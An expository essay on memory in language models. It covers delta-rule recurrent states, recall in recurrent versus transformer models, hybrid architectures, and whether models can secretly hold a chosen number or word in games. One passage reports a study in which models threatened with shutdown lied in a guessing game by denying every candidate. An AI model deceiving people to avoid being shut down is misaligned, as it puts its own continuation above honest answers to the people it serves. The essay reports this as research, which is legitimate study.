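Here β, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token, sets how much of the old value the new one replaces. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) describes the update as two steps, "remove" and "write". If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the state then returns exactly the new value, v, for that key. Gated DeltaNet, a common choice in current models, shrinks the state with a gate and then applies the delta rule. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates erasing from writing, which raised a benchmark average from 52.07 to 53.11.

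### A worked example

If each key has two entries and each value is a single number, the state is a row of two numbers, which starts at (0, 0). Storing 5 under the key (1, 0) changes the state to (5, 0).

The next value, 10, is stored under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the first key. The additive rule adds (6, 8) to the state and gets (11, 8), which returns 11 for the first key instead of 5, and 13 for the second instead of 10. With the delta rule, the state already returns 0.6 × 5 = 3 for the new key, so the update writes only the missing 7 by adding (4.2, 5.6). The new state, (9.2, 5.6), correctly returns 10 for the second key, but returns 9.2 for the first instead of 5.

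Suppose instead that the first key's value changes from 5 to 7 before anything else goes in. The delta rule writes only the difference of 2 and returns 7, while the additive rule adds 7 to the stored 5 and returns 12. The table shows both cases, with β = 1 throughout and λ = 0.9 where there is a gate.

| Rule | First key, changed from 5 to 7 | First key, after 10 goes in under the second | Second key |
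|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Additive with gate | 11.5 | 10.5 | 12.7 |
| Delta | 7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Delta with gate | 7 | 8.88 | 10 |
| Correct answer | 7 | 5 | 10 |

Under the definitions used for the nurse's chart, the delta rule's 9.2 is a case of interference rather than overwriting, because the old value can still be recovered. The query (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the second key, and applying it to the state (9.2, 5.6) returns 9.2 − 4.2 = 5, though forming that query requires knowing which key to avoid. The change from 5 to 7 is overwriting, because it leaves the state at (7, 0), as if the 5 had never been stored, and no query can recover it.

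If a model stores all three of the nurse's readings under one key for "this patient's pressure", the delta rule therefore returns 120, and the 150 is lost. The additive rule returns 405, the sum of the three readings. A real model can do better by including the time of day in the key, but the three keys will then probably overlap, and the readings will interfere with one another.

### How many items a state can hold

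Overlap between keys limits how much a state can store. With the perpendicular keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), the state (5, 10) returns the values 5 and 10 exactly. A third key, (0.6, 0.8), is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, so any state that returns the correct values for the first two must return 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 for the third. If the third value should be 4, no update rule can store it without making at least one of the other values wrong. More generally, at most d keys with d entries can be linearly independent, and the values stored for d independent keys determine what the state returns for every other key. A state therefore holds at most d arbitrary associations without error.

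Even with d associations, the model may not return every value correctly after a single pass. In the worked example, the state (5, 8.75) would return both values correctly, and the delta rule moves the state closer to it each time the two pairs recur. The first key returns about 9.2 after the first round and about 6.5 after the second.

Schlag and colleagues tested the limit by training small models to store random pairs and then look one up. Linear attention with 64-entry keys began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Versions with keys expanded to 128, 256 and 384 entries began to fail when the number of pairs was near the number of entries. Ordinary softmax attention did better than all of them, although training it became difficult beyond 500 pairs.

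They also tested updating by making 40 assignments to 20 keys, so later values often replaced earlier ones. Models learned the task with the delta rule but not with the additive rule. On Wikipedia text, with the state carried over from one stretch to the next, the delta-rule model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 29.4, while the additive model's was above 260.

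The limit of d pairs applies when the state has to return the exact value. Often the right value only has to score higher than every other candidate. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that, with random keys and values, the best possible d-by-d state can do this for n pairs as long as d² is greater than about 2n ln n. For d = 128, this gives roughly 1,160 pairs. Storing pairs by simple addition works at least up to d² = 8n ln n, or about 350 pairs. These numbers are only a guide, because the formulas hold for very large d and a model's keys aren't random. Still, they suggest that 128 pairs is too low an estimate for a state of that size.

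### Recall compared with a transformer

In practice, recurrent models fail well before their memory is full. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, some transformers and some recurrent, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the models read the birth years of five people in plain sentences separated by unrelated Wikipedia text, then had to give the first person's year. Guessing among the five years would be right 20% of the time. These are the results for the models with 8 billion parameters.

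| Background tokens | Transformers | Recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | 68.2% at best |
| 4,000 | 94.6% at best | 50.2% at best |

On 13 standard benchmarks, the same recurrent models matched or beat the transformers. Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge stored in the weights, so they don't show the weakness. A needle test can miss it too. Two of the 8-billion-parameter recurrent models always found an artificial sentence about a "magic number" planted in 8,000 tokens of text. While the model is reading, such a sentence stands out more than an ordinary detail such as a birth year.

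Each recurrent layer in the largest models holds about a million numbers, and there are 32 layers, so five names and years are far too little to fill the state. Allen-Zhu suggests that the difficulty lies in learning. Because the question comes last, a recurrent model has to learn to keep the years in its state while it processes thousands of irrelevant tokens. A transformer keeps everything and can pick out what matters when it reaches the question. Larger recurrent models did better, and Allen-Zhu doesn't rule out that much longer training would close the gap at these lengths.

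The delta rule made no consistent difference to recall. With 2,000 background tokens, models using it scored 16.5 points lower than those with a plain gate at 3 billion parameters and 1.6 points higher at 8 billion. Their lead on the standard benchmarks also disappeared once both kinds of model had direct links to the three preceding tokens. Allen-Zhu therefore asks whether the rule corrects what is stored or just makes neighbouring tokens easier to reach. The question is fair for ordinary training, but neither comparison tests giving an old key a new value, which is what the rule was designed for and where Schlag and colleagues found a clear benefit.

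Several earlier studies found that recurrent models are also worse than transformers at copying text exactly. In principle, a fixed-size state limits how much text a model can copy, because a state of B bits can't distinguish more than 2ᴮ texts. For Allen-Zhu's largest models, at 16 bits per number, that limit would be about 30 million random tokens, so the poor copying at ordinary lengths must come from how models write to the state and read from it. Tiny models reach the limit much sooner. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) reports that as sequences grew, the share of items that fixed-state models could recall fell towards zero, while a transformer's stayed stable.

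### Primacy and recency in Mamba

*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that two models of the Mamba family recalled items near the beginning and end of a list best. The models had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters and no attention. They read 8 to 128 short facts, such as "Mike likes Sara", and then had to complete one of them. Some transformers show the same U-shaped curve, but with a forgetting gate we would expect recall to be best for the latest items and to get steadily worse further back.

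The recency effect follows from the design, because each new token multiplies what remains of earlier tokens by a factor below one. The primacy effect requires some part of the state that hardly fades. Mamba's state consists of many separate channels, and the researchers looked for those in which most of the numbers kept at least 0.7 of the first token's contribution until the end of the text. Over 128 tokens, retaining that much requires an average factor of at least 0.997 per token. They found few such channels, concentrated in certain layers, especially layer 17.

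To test whether the model used these channels, Airlangga and colleagues disrupted them in the three layers that had the most of them, while the model was reading the first fact. Recall of that fact fell sharply, but disrupting the same number of randomly chosen channels left it largely intact. This shows that the primacy effect depends on a small part of the state. It is weaker evidence for a separate long-term store, because they had chosen the channels for fading slowly, and slow channels are just one end of a range of fading rates. With 32 facts, recall dropped less in the smaller model, probably because it could hardly recall the first fact even without the disruption.

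The starting state also affects recall. It is normally all zeros, so the first items go into an empty memory. When the researchers filled one layer's state with random numbers before the text began, recall of items in the middle improved and the curve became flatter.

They also put random words between the facts and the question, much as Glanzer and Cunitz had people count aloud before recall. The random words lowered recall at every position, most of all for recent facts, whereas the counting did not reduce the primacy effect.

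The dip in the middle was deeper when every fact had the same verb. Airlangga and colleagues attribute this to faster forgetting, but the model forgot more slowly with frequent repetition in their measurements. Interference is a simpler explanation, because facts that share a verb probably have keys that overlap more.

### Models that mix recurrent and attention layers

Many recent models combine the two designs, using recurrence in most layers and keeping a full cache in a few attention layers. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) notes that such hybrids often match or outperform models with attention in every layer. The ratio below for MiniMax-01 comes from *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from Raschka's *hybrid attention* and *LLM Architecture Gallery* and from *KIMI LINEAR*.

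| Model | Year | Recurrent layers per attention layer | Recurrent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | 2025 | 6 to 7 | Additive with fixed gate |
| Kimi Linear | 2025 | 3 | Delta with a gate for each row |
| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | 3 | Delta with gate |
| Ling 2.5 | 2026 | 7 | Additive with fixed gate |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | 3 | Delta with gate |

Qwen3.8-27B has 48 recurrent layers and 16 attention layers. Its cache takes 64 KiB per token, or 16 GiB for a full window of 262,144 tokens. With attention in all 64 layers it would take 64 GiB. (Other hybrids put the two kinds of memory side by side. Falcon-H1 runs attention and a recurrent state within the same layer.)

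Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained 72 small models with six kinds of recurrent layer to find out how many attention layers a hybrid needs. The proportion of attention layers hardly affected scores on ordinary language tasks, but it did affect recall on the RULER tests. Recall was between about 0.1 and 0.35 without attention, nearly doubled as the proportion rose from one layer in 25 to one in four, and then levelled off near the full transformer's 0.42. Models with a fixed gate were the exception and had almost no recall even when attention layers were added.

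That last result doesn't fit well with MiniMax-01 and Ling 2.5, which use a fixed gate at a much larger scale. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested models of at most 1.3 billion parameters on windows of 4,096 tokens, so only small models may have this weakness.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what each kind of memory does in a trained hybrid. They gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B a text, then kept only the cache or only the recurrent state before asking a question. When asked to look up an entry in a small dictionary or list, the models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy with the cache alone and scored zero with the state alone. When the text contained an instruction such as "Answer only in French", the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy in using the right language with the state alone,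 but almost never used it with the cache alone. With only the cache, they could still correctly name French when asked which language they were supposed to use, but they gave that answer in English.

Some of the failures could come from the unnatural situation of keeping only half of a model's memory, so the researchers also combined the cache from one text with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer had the fact from the first text and the language from the second. The zero for lookup doesn't show a limit on recurrent states in general, because purely recurrent models do recall some items. In a hybrid, the attention layers have apparently learned to handle exact lookup, so they can still hold the nurse's 150 after the recurrent layers have lost it.

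### Which design is closer to human working memory

As a store, the recurrent state resembles human working memory more closely than a transformer's cache does. Its capacity is limited, and adding memory chips doesn't increase it during a conversation. Its contents fade or are replaced by new ones, and the model must keep or discard an item before the question arrives. A transformer's cache has none of these properties unless software adds them. Irie and Gershman also compare the changing state to synapses that change quickly and hold short-term memories.

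A fixed-size memory can lead to some of the same mistakes people make. Afendulev and colleagues gave their hybrid models a list with words like "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and asked whether "sleep" had been on it. With only the recurrent state, the models tended to answer yes, as people often do. They also accepted "sunlight" after a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight". With only the cache, they rejected both words. But the researchers compare the state to implicit memory, which influences behaviour without conscious recall and is distinct from working memory.

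The match is also loose in its details. A state that can hold hundreds of associations far exceeds the human limit of four chunks. Its slowest channels keep the first item without rehearsal, while the usual account of human primacy depends on rehearsal. Decay may not be a similarity either, since psychologists still dispute whether it plays any part in human forgetting over a few seconds. If it doesn't, a forgetting gate is one of the biggest differences between these models and human memory.

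The best evidence of human-like errors comes from the fifteen transformers that Gong tested on the n-back task. They mistook lures for matches, as people do, although every letter was still in the cache. Gong tested no recurrent models, so the result can't show that such models are any less human in this respect. It would be useful to run the same test on a recurrent model and train a probe to find the earlier letter in its state on the trials it gets wrong. If the probe found the letter, the cause would be interference, as in the transformers. Otherwise, the letter would probably have faded or been overwritten.

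## Whether the window is a memory or a page the model rereads

A recurrent model can't reread earlier text, so it has to store whatever it will need. A transformer can attend to every earlier token in its window, and Huang and colleagues argue that this makes most tests of its working memory invalid.

1. Working memory holds information that a person can no longer perceive. In the n-back task, for example, the earlier letters have left the screen.
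2. A language model can look back at every earlier token in its window.
3. Therefore, a test whose items stay in the window doesn't test working memory.

The first premise fits the way psychologists run these tests, but it covers only the storage half of working memory. Someone multiplying 47 by 36 on paper can see both numbers but still has to keep a carried digit in mind. A test with all its items in view can therefore require working memory if it needs intermediate results. The conclusion holds better for tests of storage, such as digit span, than for tests of what a model does with the items.

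The second premise depends on whether attention is more like looking or more like remembering. Attention reads the stored keys and values, not the words themselves. If a programmer changed a word in the saved text without updating the cache, the model would keep using the old word. A person can also reread an old sentence with a new question in mind, whereas the causal mask prevents a new question from changing the model's vectors for earlier text.

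Between requests, however, the text determines what the model has. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) explain in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that a provider can reuse a saved cache only if the new request begins with exactly the same text. If a word is edited, the provider has to compute new keys and values from that point on, and no trace of the old word remains. The cache is internal to the model, as a memory would be, but anyone with the text and the model can rebuild it, which nobody can do with a person's memory.

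### A number, an object and a trick

Huang and colleagues wanted tests in which the text never contains the answer. In the first, they asked a model to think of an integer from 1 to 10 without saying it. They then supplied the model's reply themselves: "Got it! I've thought of an integer between 1 and 10." Starting from this exchange each time, they asked 200 times whether the number was 1, 200 times whether it was 2, and so on.

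A person who played honestly would have one number in mind each round, so over many rounds the rates of "yes" for the ten numbers should add up to about one. Of the 17 models, 11 had a sum of 0.05 or less, and seven of those never said yes. A few came close to one, including Llama 3.1 8B at 0.98 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085. When models did say yes, they said it most often to 7, which people also tend to pick. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models had not thought of a number.

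In the second test, a yes-no game, the model was asked to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, most often after 20 to 30 questions. GPT-4o avoided contradiction in 27 of 200 trials.

The third was a number trick in which the model had to think of four numbers, then copy, rotate, move and remove them as instructed. The steps guarantee that the last number left matches one set aside earlier, so a model that follows them will name the same number twice. Most models did this in fewer than 6% of 150 trials when they had to answer directly, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, did it in 26%.

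### What these results can prove

A sum near one is poor evidence that a model holds a number. A model that answered "yes" at random a tenth of the time would also have a sum of about one. GPT-4o's results for other ranges suggest that its good score was a coincidence.

| Range of numbers | Sum for GPT-4o (August 2024) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2.180 |
| 1 to 5 | 1.600 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.920 |
| 1 to 9 | 2.025 |
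| 1 to 10 | 1.085 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.080 |
| 1 to 30 | 0 |

A held number would give a sum of one in every range.

The comparison with people has a further flaw. A person picks a new number in each round, so the yes answers are spread over several numbers. The model began all 2,000 rounds with identical text, which gives identical keys and values apart from tiny rounding differences. If it had settled on 7 in one round, it would have settled on 7 in all of them, and it should say yes to 7 every time and to no other number. The sum would still be one, but a single number would account for all of it, which would be the sign that the model had committed to that number.

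A sum near zero is stronger evidence, because a model that had a number and answered honestly would have to answer yes to at least one question. Huang and colleagues assume honesty, arguing that models generally follow instructions and don't try to deceive. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In its guessing game, the model wrote down its chosen object in every reply, so it did have one. The experimenters then copied the conversation and asked about a different candidate in each copy. Without any threat, none of the three models denied every candidate. When told that losing would mean being shut down, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied them all in 27% of games and Qwen3 235B in 42%.

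Huang and colleagues made no threats, but they did tell the model not to reveal its number, and a model might answer no to everything for that reason. They also wrote the model's claim to have chosen a number. If a model had written its own reply, it might have answered that it couldn't keep a number in mind. GPT-4.1 came close to that answer in the number trick, where it replied that the numbers were missing. Huang and colleagues recorded this as a mistaken assumption, but the text contained no numbers.

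The yes-no game is also inconclusive. If a slip were equally likely on every question, a player would need to be right 99.2% of the time to get through 250 questions without one in 27 of 200 trials. Someone with a definite object in mind could easily misjudge one comparison in 125, especially on density or hardness.

Perfectly consistent answers also don't prove that a player has chosen anything. Kocakir and Ugurdag show this with Bulls and Cows, in which the host thinks of a five-digit number without repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. The researchers simulated one host with a fixed number and one without. For each guess, the second host listed all the numbers that fitted its earlier answers, picked one at random, scored the guess against it and then discarded it. It never contradicted itself,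 and guessers needed an average of 5.92 guesses against either host.

### Asking a model what it chose

In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows against ChatGPT's voice mode. Each time, ChatGPT said it had picked a number. It contradicted itself in every game, with the first contradiction coming between turns 4 and 7. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the guesser named that number, ChatGPT replied that only two of the digits were right. When asked for its number at the end, it gave one that conflicted with most of its answers in four games, and in the other it said it had forgotten. Five games from one account on one day can't give a reliable failure rate, but the objection that the experimenters supplied the model's claim to have picked a number doesn't apply to them.

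In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to track a model's hidden choice during a game. After every turn, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which of ten targets it had selected. GPT-4o's answer differed from its previous one on 43% of turns when the targets were numbers and 23% when they were objects or animals. For every model, almost all dialogues contained at least one change. Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in the model's internal goal.

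A simpler reading is that there was no goal to drift. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open models to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a choice the others lacked. When the models were later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten options. When the text stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%, and the drift disappeared.

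Shkolnikov infers that the models can retain a hidden choice once it exists. Huang and colleagues would not count this as retention, because the models could look the number up in the window. The experiment is better evidence that a model asked what it was thinking works out its reply from text that now includes the question, and that the reply need not describe anything that existed before the question was asked.

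### An impossibility proof and its limits

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model can't keep a secret if it has only the public conversation to go on, however skilled it is. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. Suppose the game so far fits both "lamp" and "lame", and the player asks about the letter e. The correct answer is no if the word is "lamp" and yes if it is "lame". The model's answer depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

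The proof assumes that either word could be the secret in the same conversation. It therefore doesn't apply to a model that always plays "lamp". That model's answers would all be correct, and a player who didn't know it always played "lamp" would still have several words to consider. A model could also derive its word by a fixed rule from the exact wording of the player's opening message. Without private text, the conversation determines any secret the model has. This is a serious defect in a game host, because a player could learn the word by replaying the opening, but it doesn't prevent a model from holding something unwritten.

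Kocakir and Ugurdag therefore go too far when they conclude that an unwritten decision leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware. They are right that the cache contains no information beyond the tokens it came from. But it can still hold a result computed from those tokens and never written out, just as a calculator can display a product that nobody typed in, even though the keys pressed fully determine it.

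Training may make a model's choices more stable. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B to keep its later answers about the target close to its first. This cut the share of turns with a change from 37% to 14%, although 95% of dialogues still had at least one change.

### Values in the activations that nobody wrote down

Some experiments have looked for unwritten content in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Reading Between the Dots*, models received a question followed by meaningless filler tokens and had to answer without writing out the steps. When the researchers swapped the cache entries at the filler positions between examples, the answers swapped too. A decoding method that used only the model's internal vectors recovered the intermediate values with 80% to 95% accuracy.

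This is the best evidence against the idea that a model has only the page. The filler tokens contain no information about the question, so the cache entries there must have carried content from it. The swap alone might mean only that the entries held a copy of the question. The decoded intermediate values make it much more likely that they held results the model had worked out but not written. The task spanned only one question and its answer, and was shorter and easier than keeping a number through a game.

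*Whack a mole with a broken hammer* follows a hidden state through a longer series of events. A small model read about the events without acting on them, and the text never included the name of the current state. A classifier identified the state from the model's activations 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% from the transcript alone and 20% for always guessing the most common state. The gap suggests that the model had done some of the tracking, although earlier experiments with objects in boxes found little sign of a running record. A better classifier might have got more out of the transcript, and the result doesn't show that the model used the state for anything.

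Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". As the models wrote the sentence, their activations contained a representation of aquariums. The representation was weaker when the models were told not to think about the word, but still stronger than normal. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* reports a weaker form of the same effect, and *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* extends the finding to the Qwen3 models.

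Keeping aquariums in mind while writing about something else resembles working memory but may not require it, because the model could reread the word in its instructions at every token and had no task that depended on it. Two other experiments by Lindsey avoid the rereading problem by adding content to the activations that appears nowhere in the text. In one, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.1 that they might inject a thought, then added the activation pattern for a concept such as text in capital letters. With the best settings, the model noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time.

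In the other experiment, they put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. When they asked about it in the next turn, the model called it an accident. When they had also added the pattern for bread to the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same both times, so the model's answer must have drawn on the earlier activations. These experiments show that unwritten content can reach later tokens through the cache. Because the experimenters supplied that content, the results don't show that a model puts its own choices there.

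A similar approach could improve the number game. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that an open model had settled on an answer before writing it. The method applies a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, at several positions before the answer begins, so that it can't pick up the answer's own words. In the number game, one could look for a particular number in the activations at the end of "I've thought of an integer". If one turned up, swapping it for another should change which question gets a yes. That change would be evidence that the model was holding a number, even if it always chose 7.

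### Private reasoning and what happens when it is dropped

The steps that a reasoning model writes before it replies may be invisible to the user. If the model writes "I'll take 4" in those steps, it has made a real choice, since the program could have picked another token, and later tokens can attend to the 4. Strictly, the model has written the number down rather than held it in mind, but a user trying to guess the number can't tell the difference as long as the note stays in the context window.

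Many services delete the reasoning after each turn. The next request then contains "Got it! I've thought of a number" but not the number itself, 4. The vectors at "Got it" had carried some information about the 4, because they could attend to it. That information is also lost, because removing the reasoning changes the text before those words, so the provider has to recompute their vectors.

According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, by late November 2026 providers differed on whether a model's earlier reasoning stayed in its context window. OpenAI's guidance described conversations in which reasoning disappears after each turn, but developers could choose to keep it. Anthropic's service removed earlier reasoning for older Claude models and kept it by default for newer ones. OpenAI did not document what its voice mode does with earlier reasoning.

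Baldelli and colleagues measured the difference on four open reasoning models. After four turns of Hangman, they asked for the secret word in one copy of the conversation. In other copies, they asked whether each of five words was the secret one. All five fitted the game so far, and one was the word the model had named. To pass, a model had to confirm that word and reject the rest.

| What the model kept between turns | Hangman games passed |
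|---|---|
| Only the public conversation | 2% to 12% |
| Notes retrieved by four existing memory systems | 0% to 14% |
| All of its reasoning | 82% to 98% |
| A short private note, rewritten every turn | 76% to 100% |

The memory systems didn't help because they store what people and models say in the conversation, and nobody had said the word. The private notes were usually shorter than 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the saved reasoning.

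A place for notes isn't always enough. In a second game, the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness. Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness and passed at most 20% of the time, whichever kind of memory it had. Private notes can also leak or contain mistakes, so Kocakir and Ugurdag propose keeping the secret and the scoring in ordinary software that the model can't read until the game ends.

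Huang and colleagues found that reasoning models did no better than other models in the number-guessing game. This isn't surprising, since the scripted reply gave them no chance to write a number before claiming to have one. In the number trick, DeepSeek-R1 scored 39.3% in an early version of the study and 100% in a later one. The early instructions included one removal too many and gave the wrong count of remaining numbers, which probably explains the low score.

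DeepSeek-R1's perfect score is not evidence that it kept four numbers in memory throughout the trick. It could have chosen them when it began to reason, then worked through all the steps in writing and reported the result. Models that can't write out their steps don't have this option. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 2.7% when it answered directly and 32% when it could reason step by step.

### What the rival comparisons predict

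If working memory is an imperfect comparison, others may do better. Each of the following makes at least one prediction that sets it apart.

| Comparison | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Computer RAM | The model recalls any item exactly, wherever it is and however similar the others are |
| Processor registers | The model can use every item at once, without searching for it |
| Notebook | Whatever the model doesn't write down is lost |
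| Episodic memory | Recalling one item makes the items next to it easier to recall |
| Cue-based retrieval in reading | Wrong answers come from items that share the features of the right one |
| A small focus within a larger store | The model can work with only a few items at a time, however large its window |

RAM, the comparison Karpathy first used, fits the way the window stores text well. *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) found that transformers could retrieve particular earlier words after any amount of intervening text, while an older recurrent network kept only a rough gist that faded quickly. But models also confuse a current value with superseded ones and mistake lures for matches. RAM doesn't cause these errors, because a computer fetches data from it by address, regardless of similar values at other addresses.

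Registers are the few slots inside a processor that hold the data for its next operation. Some people compare the context window with them, but the vector in the residual stream at each position resembles a register more than the window does. A layer works directly only on that vector and has to fetch everything else through attention.

The notebook comparison explains the Hangman results better than the other comparisons do. A model whose reasoning disappears loses its word, and a private note of a few dozen tokens restores it. The comparison fails for the filler tokens, because a page of dots looks the same whatever the question was, yet swapping the dots' cache entries swapped the answers. A closer comparison is a notebook in which the reader pencils a comment beside each word on first reading and later consults only the comments.

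Psychologists often explain episodic recall with retrieved-context models, in which people store each item together with a slowly changing mental context. Remembering an item brings back its context, which helps cue the items just before and after it. Transformers have something similar in induction heads, the attention heads that let a model copy a long list of digits. But an induction head favours only the item that came next, while the retrieved context also gives people some help recalling the previous one. Researchers could test this by giving a model one word from the middle of a list and comparing how often it recalls the word before it and the word after it.

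Park (2026), in *Position*, rejects the comparison with episodic memory. In people, the word "summer" can bring back a whole day at the beach, because the hippocampus rebuilds the episode from a fragment. Park argues that a prompt merely triggers the next word, much as a cue triggers a habit, and that models learn gradually from many examples, as people learn skills. The point about gradual learning applies to training but not to the window, where a model can use a fact after seeing it once. Park himself names learning from a single exposure as a mark of explicit memory, which includes episodic memory.

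Research on reading offers a closer parallel to attention. In "The nurse who met the doctors was tired", a reader who reaches "was" has to find its subject. According to cue-based theories, the reader searches memory for a singular noun that can be a subject, and other nouns with some of these features interfere. Similarly, a query in attention gives a high score to every key that resembles it. In 2021, Ryu and Lewis found that certain attention heads in GPT-2 showed this kind of interference.

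Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, point out two weaknesses in that work. The earlier researchers had to pick out the attention heads that specialise in grammar, and GPT-2 makes hundreds of retrievals in parallel, which is implausible for a person. Timkey and Linzen built a recurrent model with a single attention head and found that it showed interference from both meaning and grammar, as people do.

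Oh and Linzen (2026) report that recent large models predict the next word better but explain people's reading behaviour worse, which they attribute partly to the models' stronger short-term memory. Cue-based retrieval may therefore describe how attention selects an item without predicting how often retrieval will fail in a large model.

The last comparison comes from Cowan, who holds that people have about four chunks in the focus of attention, within a larger set of memories that are active but not in focus. In a language model, the context window would be the larger set, and the focus would be whatever attention has brought into the residual stream at the current position. This would explain how a model can find any one of 200 items but can't say what most of them have in common, or can report two current values correctly but fail with 46.

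A model's focus need not have a fixed size. The bandwidth account of Schnabel and colleagues predicts that a task gets harder as the model has to carry more information forward, so 50 items that reduce to a short running count should be easier than 10 that the model must keep separate. An experiment could test this account against Cowan's by keeping the length of the text constant, allowing no written reasoning, and varying both the number of items and the information needed from each. If accuracy always dropped at about the same number of items, that would favour Cowan's account, whereas a drop at fewer items when more information was needed from each would favour the bandwidth account.
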